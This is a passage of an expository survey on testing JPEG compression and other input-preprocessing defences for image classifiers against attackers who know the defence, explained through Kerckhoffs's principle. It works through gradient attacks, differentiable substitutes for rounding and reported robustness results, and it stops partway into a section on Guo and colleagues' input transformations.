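# Assuming a knowledgeable attacker when testing compression and other input preprocessing as a defence for image classifiers

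## Kerckhoffs's principle and the attacker who knows the defence

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat" to a picture. An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image, or adversarial example. Some defences retrain the network. Others take less work because they leave the network unchanged and process the input instead. For example, the operator might compress every incoming image with JPEG and decompress it before classifying it. Compression discards fine detail that people don't notice, which may include the attacker's changes.

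How well compression protects a classifier depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who doesn't know about the compression step will look for image changes that fool the network alone, while one who does can look for changes that still fool it after compression. Nineteenth-century cryptographers also had to decide how much knowledge to assume an attacker had, and they settled on Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires the designer to assume that the enemy knows how the protection works. Researchers have often tested image defences without this assumption, and much of the robustness they reported disappeared when someone tested with it.

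### Small changes and how attackers find them

Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought adversarial images to wide attention in 2013, more or less by accident. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, the group wanted to see what a network had learnt, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. Work on spam filters had exposed much the same weakness in simpler classifiers from 2004 onwards.

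Testing a defence against "almost invisible" changes requires a numerical limit on their size. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps how far the attacker may change any single pixel value. Images commonly store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 in either direction. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They keep the budgets because a precise limit makes a claim checkable, and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker.

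Two figures then describe a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the attacker has made the most damaging changes the budget allows. Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the classifier on the test images. Testers can't measure robust accuracy directly, because they would have to try every permitted version of each image. At ε = 8/255 each pixel value has up to 17 possible settings, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such values, so the number of permitted versions can run to about 185,000 digits. Testers instead run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed on images that survived the first.

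The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A classifier f comes with a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. PGD leaves the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the loss, and the size of the effect. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attacker moves every value by a small step α, perhaps 2/255. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to a distance of ε, and any value outside the 0 to 255 range back inside it. The attacker repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps, often from a random starting point.

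With a preprocessing step g in front of the classifier f, the system becomes f(g(x)). An attacker who does not know about g tries to raise the loss of f(x) instead of the loss of f(g(x)). Suppose that g rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, and that the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8. An attacker who does not know about the rounding might lower a pixel from 97 to 89, but both values round to 96, so the change is lost. An attacker who knows about the rounding can choose a pixel of value 89 and lower it by 2. The pixel then rounds to 80 instead of 96, so a change of 2 before g becomes a change of 16 after it.

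### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the key

In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, reviewed the ciphers on offer to the French army and thought very little of them. He complained that scholars and professors were recommending wartime ciphers whose key a moderately experienced codebreaker would find in under an hour.

Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. For convenience, it should suit the telegraph, be easy to carry and take little mental effort to use. It should also be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. He is best known for requiring that the system not need to be secret, and that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. He also wanted a key that the correspondents could remember without notes and change whenever they liked.

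Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the tables, code dictionaries and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that an army has to issue its equipment to many people, so even without treachery, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement in which one of them takes part. He recalled a Spaniard who had stolen the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. He would have scrapped the code dictionary then in service for this reason alone. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

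A key is a different kind of secret, because it is small and the people who use it can replace it. An army that loses a key can pick a new one, without the compiling, printing and distributing needed to replace a code dictionary. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe think that people who quote the principle often forget this clause about replacement. Kerckhoffs himself was less optimistic about it than his admirers, calling the freedom to change keys essential but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. He also pointed out that once the enemy has worked out a key, they can immediately read every further message written with it.

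Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the idea its mathematical form. It treats a cipher as a family of transformations, with a key that picks one of them, and assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every transformation in the family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often know less than this, and gave two replies. First, ignorance of the method can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker is unsure which of three ciphers produced a message, the family can be enlarged to include all three, with the choice of cipher as part of the key. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually discover the system.

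Both replies carry over to images fairly well. If an attacker is unsure whether a service applies JPEG, a blur or nothing at all, the key has only three possible values, which gives little secrecy. Shannon also observed that a cipher with a single transformation has no secrecy, because the enemy then has the same information as the intended recipient. A fixed compression step, such as JPEG at one quality setting, likewise has no key. The analogy is loose, because the attacker wants to fool the classifier and not to read a message, but any protection against an attacker who knows about the compression still has to come from what it does to the image.

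### The principle reaches machine learning

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to a detector of suspicious network traffic. The detector averages the last n items of traffic to find a centre and flags anything further than a distance r from it. Because the centre keeps updating, an attacker can move it by sending items that pass as normal. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and, at every moment, the trained model. They justified the assumption about the model separately, on the grounds that anyone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can train much the same detector.

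That assumption let them work out the best possible attack, when a weaker assumption might have yielded only a plausible one. The attacker places each item just inside the alarm boundary, on the line towards the malicious item that the attacker wants the detector to accept eventually. Under the simplest updating rule, each item shifts the centre by r/n, so the number of items needed grows only in proportion to the distance the centre must move. Earlier work had found exponential growth, which is far more reassuring, but for a detector that never discards old data and so adapts ever more slowly.

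Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, divided the attacker's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the feature representation (how the system turns real objects into numbers), the learning algorithm, the learnt parameters, and feedback from the deployed system. They accepted that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic and did not object to also studying weaker attackers, but they warned that a designer who relies on a secret must justify it well or risk a catastrophic weakness that nobody foresaw. A preprocessing step fits most naturally under feature representation. This makes it harder to justify treating the step as secret, because they describe the algorithm and the feature representation as the least that security studies often assume the attacker knows.

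In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten published methods for detecting adversarial images, at three levels of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker did not know that a detector was present. The limited-knowledge attacker knew the scheme and how the detector was trained, but had to build a stand-in for the trained detector itself. The perfect-knowledge attacker knew the detector down to its parameters. Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge test to show that some detectors failed even against an opponent that weak. Other researchers evidently thought it was enough to test at that level, because Carlini and colleagues report in the 2019 guide that the two regret not having made the purpose explicit and ask people not to cite the paper in support of such tests.

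Carlini and colleagues write in the guide that "It is not reasonable to assume the defense algorithm can be held secret". This holds even when the attacker has no direct access to the model. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each image qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single fixed random vector added to every output of the network does not qualify, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one and recover the vector.

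Compression gives a more specific reason to assume a knowledgeable attacker, because the designs of standardised codecs are public. Liang, Pun and Lin (2026) make this argument in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, which studies a defence for learned codecs. These are neural networks trained to compress and reconstruct images, and are a possible successor to JPEG. The defence first adjusts each incoming image by gradient descent so that the codec compresses and reconstructs it well. An earlier group had tested this refinement by switching it off while they prepared the attack and switching it on only to measure the result. Liang and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic and inconsistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. When they also gave the attacker the refinement step, using their own faster version of it, a classifier working on the codec's output scored 28.1%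 at a budget of 8/255, against 0.4% without the defence. The defence therefore still helped against an attacker with full knowledge of it, although the classifier got most of the images wrong.

Their argument seems right about the algorithm. A codec is of little use as a standard unless both sender and receiver have it, so a defence cannot sensibly depend on hiding a standard that is meant to be published. But a published standard does not reveal whether a particular website runs that codec in front of its classifier, and experiments are needed to measure how much protection this uncertainty gives in practice.

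### One attacker, several names

These papers all distinguish attackers by what they know, but they use different terms and sometimes give the same term opposite meanings.

| What the attacker has | Carlini and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, defence included | white-box | perfect-knowledge, white-box | white-box |
| The undefended model, but not the defence | zero-knowledge | no separate name | grey-box |
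| The type of features and usually the algorithm, but not the trained parameters | no separate name | limited-knowledge, grey-box | no separate name |
| Little beyond the ability to send queries and read the answers | black-box | zero-knowledge, black-box | no separate name |

The literature is less consistent than the table suggests. Liang and colleagues also describe an older codec defence, which tries out several transformations of the input, as effective in the black-box setting. They contrast this with a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the transformations. This implies that their black-box attacker does not know the defence, so the paper uses two names for much the same lack of knowledge.

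The labels "grey-box" and "black-box" do not rank attackers by strength, although "grey-box" sounds stronger. Consider one attacker who has every weight of the classifier f but does not know that the preprocessing g is applied first, and another who knows almost nothing but can send images to the defended system and read the answers. Against a preprocessing defence, the second attacker may well do more damage, because every answer comes from f(g(x)) and therefore carries information about g, while the first attacker never interacts with g at all. A claim that a defence is "robust in the black-box setting" could refer to either attacker.

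From here on, an "unaware attacker" may know the classifier and its gradients but does not know about the preprocessing. An "informed attacker" knows the whole defended system, including the preprocessing, except for any secret the defender is explicitly allowed to keep under the threat model. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

### An informed attacker can still attack badly

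Granting the attacker full knowledge does not guarantee a good test, as Pavel Laskov discovered three years after he and Kloft had invoked Kerckhoffs. In 2013 he and Nedim Šrndić built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it themselves, so they could know everything about the system. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files. They called this robustness surprising and suggested that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

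Biggio and Roli, who describe this episode, offer a simpler explanation. They say the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for nonlinear ones. The gradient of the classifier gives the direction in which to change a file, so an attacker doesn't need to invert anything. Biggio, Roli and others followed the gradient and evaded nonlinear classifiers fairly easily. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method and found that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable after all.

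Biggio and colleagues write that an attacker with perfect knowledge provides a lower bound on a classifier's performance under attack. This holds if the attacker makes the best possible use of that knowledge, because nobody who knows less can do better. A measured robust accuracy is instead an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, because it comes from one actual attack, which may be a poor one.

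Preprocessing makes poor attacks especially likely. With the rounding step, for example, a tiny change to a pixel leaves the rounded value unchanged almost everywhere, so the gradient through g is zero. An informed attacker who applies PGD directly to f(g(x)) gets a zero gradient, and the image never changes. The tester then records excellent robust accuracy, even though the adversarial images within the budget still exist and another attacker could find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images. Attackers can get around it by querying the system, choosing a different loss, or using the real g in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. If the preprocessing is randomised, they need to average the gradient over many draws.

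Each of these responds to a particular obstacle, which is roughly what makes an attack adaptive. The attacker has studied this defence, asked why the usual attacks might fail against it, and aimed at the weak point. Carlini and colleagues think tests with standard attacks at their default settings are of very limited use, because other people tuned those attacks on other defences. They want researchers who finish a new defence to try as hard as they can to break it, which is difficult when they have only just convinced themselves that it works.

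## JPEG compression, from promising defence to differentiable target

JPEG was an obvious choice for the first compression defences because almost any computer can run it. In 2016 and 2017, researchers reported that compressing adversarial images with JPEG undid much of the damage, but they had computed their attacks without accounting for the compression. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) included the compression in the calculation, and most of the protection disappeared.

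### How JPEG changes an image

JPEG first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. Brightness is a weighted average, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. People see fine detail better in brightness than in colour, so the encoder halves the resolution of the two colour channels in each direction, for instance by averaging every 2 by 2 square of pixels. This step, chroma subsampling, discards three quarters of the colour values.

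The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The transform rewrites the block's 64 values as 64 coefficients, each of which measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains:

C(u,v) = ¼ · a(u) · a(v) · Σ B(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here B(x,y) is the value at position (x,y) in the block, u and v run from 0 to 7, and a is 1/√2 at zero and 1 elsewhere. When u and v are both 0, every cosine equals 1 and the coefficient is the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, so it measures the block's overall brightness. Higher values of u and v correspond to finer detail. The transform itself loses no information, because its inverse recovers the block exactly.

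Most of the loss happens in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient C by a number Q, the quantiser, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. It stores those whole numbers, using further compression that loses nothing. To decode the image, the decoder multiplies each whole number by Q again, inverts the cosine transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts the result to red, green and blue. A coefficient therefore comes back as

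Q · round(C / Q)

JPEG uses a table with a separate quantiser for each of the 64 coefficients. At quality 50, the brightness table runs from 10 for some of the broadest patterns to 121 for some of the finest. The quality setting q multiplies the whole table by 50/q below 50 and by 2 − q/50 from 50 upwards, so quality 25 doubles every quantiser and quality 75 halves it.

Suppose a block's overall-brightness coefficient is 37 and its quantiser at quality 50 is 16. Since 37/16 is about 2.3, the encoder stores 2 and the decoder returns 32. If an attacker adds 2 to the coefficient, 39/16 is about 2.4, which also rounds to 2, so the change disappears. If the attacker adds 4, 41/16 is about 2.6, so the encoder stores 3 and the decoder returns 48. The change of 4 has become a change of 16, which makes every pixel in the block two levels brighter.

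Quantisation erases some perturbations and enlarges others. An attacker who may change each pixel value by only 1 can still move the overall-brightness coefficient by 8, half its quantiser, by changing all 64 brightness values in the same direction. The same budget is much less useful against the finest ripples, where the quantiser is around 100 and most coefficients in ordinary photographs are small, so an attacker who ignores JPEG will waste much of the budget on them.

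### The first tests

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, observed that nearly all image datasets consist of JPEG files. A classifier trained on them has therefore seen only images that JPEG can produce. An adversarial perturbation will almost certainly take an image outside that set, and they hoped that compressing the image again would bring it back.

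They attacked OverFeat, an image classifier, on the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε where PGD takes many small ones. They computed the gradient through OverFeat alone, then compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75.

| Budget | Accuracy after attack | After attack and JPEG |
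|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

OverFeat's accuracy on the original images was 58%, so JPEG repaired most of the damage at the smallest budget but little of it at the larger ones. Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any change of the same size would work as well. They took the changes JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, below the 23% with no treatment. JPEG's benefit evidently depends on where it makes its changes, although they said they did not understand why it worked.

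They wrote that JPEG "cannot, by itself, guard against the security risk of adversarial examples", because larger perturbations survived compression while still being barely visible. They did not test an attacker who planned for JPEG, so even the 48% accuracy was measured against an unaware attacker.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) were more optimistic in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and a set of German traffic signs. Strong compression leaves visible block edges that confuse a classifier, so besides compressing the input, they retrained their classifier on images compressed at qualities from 100 down to 20, in steps of 10, which they called "vaccination". This produced nine classifiers. Each one classified the image at all nine qualities, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label.

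On CIFAR-10, FGSM at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) cut the original classifier's accuracy from 83% to 29%, and the 81 votes brought it back to 80%. On the traffic signs, where the budget was four times as large, the votes raised accuracy from 41% to 73%. The ensemble's accuracy was higher against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, at 83% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on the signs. But DeepFool's images lie just over the boundary between two labels, so a slight disturbance may push them back. On CIFAR-10, even JPEG at quality 100, which hardly quantises, removed much of DeepFool's effect. Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool mostly alters colour, which JPEG subsamples at every quality.

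In all these comparisons, the attacker had targeted the original classifier. Das and colleagues also attacked the vaccinated classifiers one at a time and found that each attack had little effect on most of the others. They reasoned that if an attack fooled one classifier, the rest could outvote it. They discussed an attacker who knew about the whole scheme only briefly and ran no experiment to test one. They wrote that the operator could simply choose a different combination of JPEG quality levels.

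That reply makes the combination of qualities a sort of key, in Kerckhoffs's sense, since the operator can replace it. It protects the classifier only if an attacker can't make one image that works against many combinations. (Das and colleagues later built SHIELD, which draws qualities at random.)

### A smooth substitute for rounding

The obvious way to attack a classifier with JPEG in front of it is to follow the gradient through both. Most of JPEG is easy to differentiate, since the colour conversion is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, the subsampling is an average, and the cosine transform is another matrix multiplication. Rounding is the exception because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as in the earlier example of rounded pixels. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which is about perturbing photographs so that people can't use them to make deepfakes, measured the gradient through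 standard JPEG and found that it was exactly zero at every pixel.

Shin and Song replaced rounding, for the purpose of computing the attack, with

r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

The extra term is the cube of the distance to the nearest whole number. That distance is never more than 0.5, so r(x) never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its derivative, however, is

r′(x) = 3 · (x − round(x))²

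which is zero only at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. For the coefficient of 37, x is 37/16 = 2.3125, and r(x) is about 2.03. The substitute decodes the coefficient to about 32.5 instead of 32, a small error, and its derivative is 0.29. At 39 the derivative has risen to 0.57.

This derivative happens to suit an attacker. It is largest for coefficients close to a rounding threshold, where a small change produces a large jump in the rounded value, and close to zero for coefficients near a multiple of their quantiser, including the many high-frequency coefficients that JPEG will round to zero. The gradient therefore tends to direct the attacker's limited perturbation budget towards changes that will survive compression.

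Shin and Song tested the attack on the ResNet-50 classifier with the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. They ran FGSM and an iterative version with ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. They used the substitute only to compute the perturbation, then tested the informed attack against real JPEG compression by passing the attacked images through TensorFlow's ordinary encoder and decoder.

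At quality 25, ResNet-50 scored 60.2% on unattacked images. With a budget of 1/255, the iterative attack from an unaware attacker reduced this to 52.0%, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the attack lowered accuracy by only eight percentage points. The informed attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and even a single FGSM step with the substitute reduced it to 22.5%. At quality 50 and 3/255, accuracy was 30.4% under the unaware iterative attack and 0.6% under the informed one.

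### Attacking several qualities at once

Those figures are for an attacker who knows the quality setting. This knowledge matters a great deal because the setting determines where the rounding thresholds lie. In the worked example, raising the coefficient from 37 to 41 changed the decoded value from 32 to 48 at quality 50, a fourfold magnification. The same increase has no effect at quality 75, where the quantiser is 8 and both coefficients decode to 40, or at quality 25, where the quantiser is 32 and both decode to 32.

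Shin and Song found the same thing for whole images. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy, in per cent, on images from their iterative attack. Each row is one attack, and the columns compare no JPEG with JPEG at three qualities.

| Budget, and what the attack was computed against | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| 1/255, classifier alone | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
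| 1/255, quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| 1/255, all four at once | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| 3/255, classifier alone | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| 3/255, quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| 3/255, all four at once | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

The attack tuned to quality 25 barely hurts the classifier without JPEG, which still has 62.2% accuracy. The attack tuned to quality 50 leaves accuracy at 45.9% at quality 25, slightly higher than the unaware attack does. On their own, these results would support Das and colleagues' proposal to counter an informed attacker by switching JPEG quality.

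But an attacker doesn't have to bet on one quality. In the rows marked "all four at once", Shin and Song computed a loss Lᵢ for each of four versions of the defended system (no JPEG and qualities 75, 50 and 25) and followed a weighted sum of the four gradients:

Σᵢ ( 1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ) ) · ∇Lᵢ

Versions with lower loss get larger weights, so the attack concentrates on those that the image does not yet fool. If the four losses are 3, 1, 1 and 1, for example, the first version gets a weight of about 0.29 and the others about 0.90 each.

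An image designed to fool the classifier on all four versions is less effective than one tuned to a single version. At quality 25 and a budget of 1/255, the combined attack leaves 27.9% accuracy, compared with 12.9% for the attack tuned to that quality, so an operator gains something by hiding the setting. The gain is small in absolute terms at larger budgets. At quality 50 and 3/255, the combined attack leaves 4.6% accuracy and the tuned one 0.6%, both too low to be useful to an operator.

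Shin and Song also ran targeted attacks, which are much harder because they succeed only if the classifier returns one particular wrong label out of the 1,000. With a budget of 7/255, JPEG at quality 25 cut the unaware attack's success rate from 99.2% to 0.1%. The combined attack succeeded 69.1% of the time at quality 25 and 97.2% without JPEG. Shin and Song highlight the increase from 0.1% to 69.1% as a 691-fold improvement, which is correct but fragile, since 0.1% of 1,000 images is a single image. At 9/255, the combined attack reached 82.9% at quality 25, according to their results table (their text has 89.2%).

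Shin and Song tested the combined attack only at the JPEG qualities it was computed against, so their results do not show how well it would work at quality 60. They also did not attack the 81-vote ensemble. Still, a single perturbation worked at three qualities and without JPEG, which makes it hard to believe Das and colleagues' assumption that an attack could distort the image for only one of their classifiers at a time.

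### New quantisation tables

Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, tried to improve the compression itself by replacing JPEG with its successor JPEG2000, which uses wavelets and has no 8 by 8 blocks. With both codecs at their strongest compression, a classifier attacked with FGSM at a budget of 5 pixel levels scored 63% with JPEG2000 and 48% with JPEG. They tested only attackers unaware of the defence, so the comparison doesn't show which codec would defend better against an informed one.

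*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) kept JPEG but redesigned its quantisation table. JPEG's designers chose large quantisers for high-frequency coefficients because people hardly see the fine detail they encode. Liu and colleagues measured FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost evenly over all 64 coefficients, so the standard table leaves much of the perturbation intact. They also found that classifiers rely on some of the fine detail that JPEG discards. Their table uses a quantiser of 20 for the 15 coefficients that vary most across ordinary images and 30 for the other 49.

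"Feature Distillation" proposes a remedy for the fact that rounding can enlarge a perturbation. In its "two-pass" version, the camera quantises the image before the attacker touches it, and the operator quantises it again with the same table before classification. With the quantiser of 16 from the earlier example, the first pass turns 37 into 32. If the attacker then adds 4, the second pass rounds the resulting 36 back to 32. Because the first pass has moved every coefficient to the middle of its rounding interval, the attacker has to change a coefficient by at least half the quantiser to have any effect.

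A budget of ε pixel levels can move a coefficient by at most 8ε, so a quantiser larger than 16ε erases every permitted perturbation. This guarantee would hold against any attacker, informed or not, but only for small budgets. The quantiser of 30 covers budgets up to about 1.9 pixel levels, and the quantiser of 20 up to 1.25. For the common budget of 8 pixel levels (8/255), every quantiser would have to exceed 128, which is more than the largest entry in JPEG's own brightness table at quality 50. The remedy also requires the operator to control the camera, because an attacker who uploads their own file can skip the first pass.

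The "one-pass" version quantises only once, after the attack. Liu and colleagues first tested both versions on 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, using six standard attacks computed on the classifier alone. On average, the classifier still labelled 56% of the attacked images correctly with one pass and 91% with two, compared with 3.5% with no defence and 21% with ordinary JPEG at quality 90. Accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point.

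They then tested against an attacker who knew the defence, which many of their contemporaries did not do. The attacker used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), running the real preprocessing on the forward pass and a differentiable substitute on the backward pass. They report results only for the one-pass version, with the original quantisers and with quantisers two and three times as large.

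| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation, one pass | 77% | 10% |
| Same, quantisers doubled | 76% | 42% |
| Same, quantisers tripled | 74% | 60% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last row, which shows a much better trade-off than ordinary JPEG offers. They admit that the defence is not completely immune. With the quantisers from the unaware test, however, accuracy was only 10%, though on a different classifier from the one that had scored 56%. They don't give the attacker's budget with these results, so the 60% is hard to compare with anything else.

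A better attack may well also lower the 60% figure. In BPDA as Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker takes the gradient at the processed image and applies it directly to the original, as though the preprocessing had changed nothing. Shin and Song's substitute follows the quantisation more closely and works with any quantisation table, so an attacker could insert the new quantisers into it. Liu and colleagues report no such test. Until someone runs it, 60% is only an upper bound, and we don't know how far a better attack would lower it.

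Mahmood and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested Feature Distillation against an attacker who cannot see the classifier's parameters. The attacker has some of the training images, sends them to the defended system and records the labels it returns. The attacker then trains a separate network on those labels, attacks it with a gradient method, and submits the resulting images to the defended system. Because the labels come from the defended system, the attacker's network also learns something about the preprocessing.

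Feature Distillation gave little protection. When the attacker had all of the CIFAR-10 training images, it improved accuracy under attack by 13.8 percentage points over no defence. When the attacker had fewer images, it did about as well as no defence or worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, it generally did worse than no defence, however many images the attacker had. However, Liu and colleagues had designed it for ImageNet photographs, and a CIFAR-10 picture contains only sixteen blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Mahmood and colleagues chose new parameters for their datasets, but the weak results may not hold for larger images.

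In an earlier test that they also called black-box, Liu and colleagues reported 81% for one pass and 99% for two. Their attacker trained a copy of the classifier on the original training data and never queried the defended system. Mahmood and colleagues think this explains the difference, which seems likely because such an attacker learns nothing about the quantisation.

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, varied the quantisation across the image instead. A second neural network estimates where the objects are, and the encoder compresses the background more heavily than the objects. Attackers usually perturb the whole image, so much of the perturbation falls on background that the classifier does not need. This method restored the correct label for 82% of 300 ImageNet images, compared with 52% for ordinary JPEG at its best setting.

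Prakash and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, but the attacker knew only the classifier, not the encoder. They found that adversarial noise misled their first object-finding network, so they made it steadier by averaging its output over several slightly perturbed copies of the image. Averaging helps against noise aimed at something else, but an informed attacker could target the object-finder directly, or put the whole perturbation on the object, where the encoder preserves it. They tested neither attack, so the 82% result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

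### Closer approximations of JPEG

Attackers have meanwhile improved how they approximate JPEG's rounding step. A popular alternative to the cubic formula is straight-through rounding, which rounds exactly in the forward pass and treats the derivative of rounding as 1 in the backward pass. The attacker then computes the loss on the same image that the classifier will receive. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, this method gives every pixel a non-zero gradient at qualities 50, 75 and 90.

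Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, set out to match the standard JPEG software as closely as possible. Their version is differentiable with respect to the image, the quality setting, the quantisation tables and the colour conversion. Its output is closer to real JPEG than that of the best earlier version by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 decibels at strong compression, which means squared errors roughly two and nine times smaller. The improvement at strong compression matters for testing defences because JPEG had appeared to protect best at those settings. Reich and colleagues also report strong attacks using their version.

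An attacker still has to handle an unknown quality setting. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) treats this as a separate problem from rounding, because social networks choose the quality at which they compress uploads. It uses data to choose the setting for its simulated JPEG. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, search for the right quality instead of averaging over several, and need only one query to the target per image. When they fixed the quality in advance, their attack succeeded on 66% of images at quality 80 but on only 13% at quality 70 and 12% at quality 90. With the search, it succeeded on 64% to 66% at all three, but average image distortion nearly doubled.

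## Non-differentiable and random transformations: the defence of Guo and colleagues

JPEG follows a fixed procedure, which attackers learnt to imitate with a smooth formula. A defender might respond with a transformation that is harder to imitate, or one that changes at random every time the classifier runs. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried both. They cited Kerckhoffs and wanted a defence that would still work when the attacker knew something about it, but none of their experiments included an attacker who knew which transformation they used. A few months later, other researchers tested the defence against such an attacker, and accuracy fell to zero.

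### Five transformations

Three of the transformations are simple. Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Bit-depth reduction cuts each pixel value from 8 bits to 3, which leaves 8 possible levels instead of 256. The third is JPEG compression at quality 75.

Total variation minimisation is more elaborate. It discards about half the pixel values at random, then looks for the simplest image that agrees with the rest. If M is a mask that equals 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, the new image z minimises

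‖M · (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z)

The first term measures how much z differs from the original x at the kept values. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ (0.03 in these experiments) sets the weight given to smoothness. Small scattered changes add to the total variation, so the minimisation removes many of them, along with some real texture.

Image quilting rebuilds the input image from pieces of other photographs. Guo and colleagues cut a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from ImageNet's training images. For each position in the input image, the program finds the K patches that match it best, picks one of them at random, and trims the overlaps to hide the seams. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, so the attacker can only influence which patches the program picks.

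### Three tests against unaware attackers

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with four standard methods: FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a perturbation of small Euclidean length. They measured each perturbation by dividing its Euclidean length by that of the image. Most of their main results use a ratio of 0.06, or roughly 8 levels per pixel value in an image of medium brightness.

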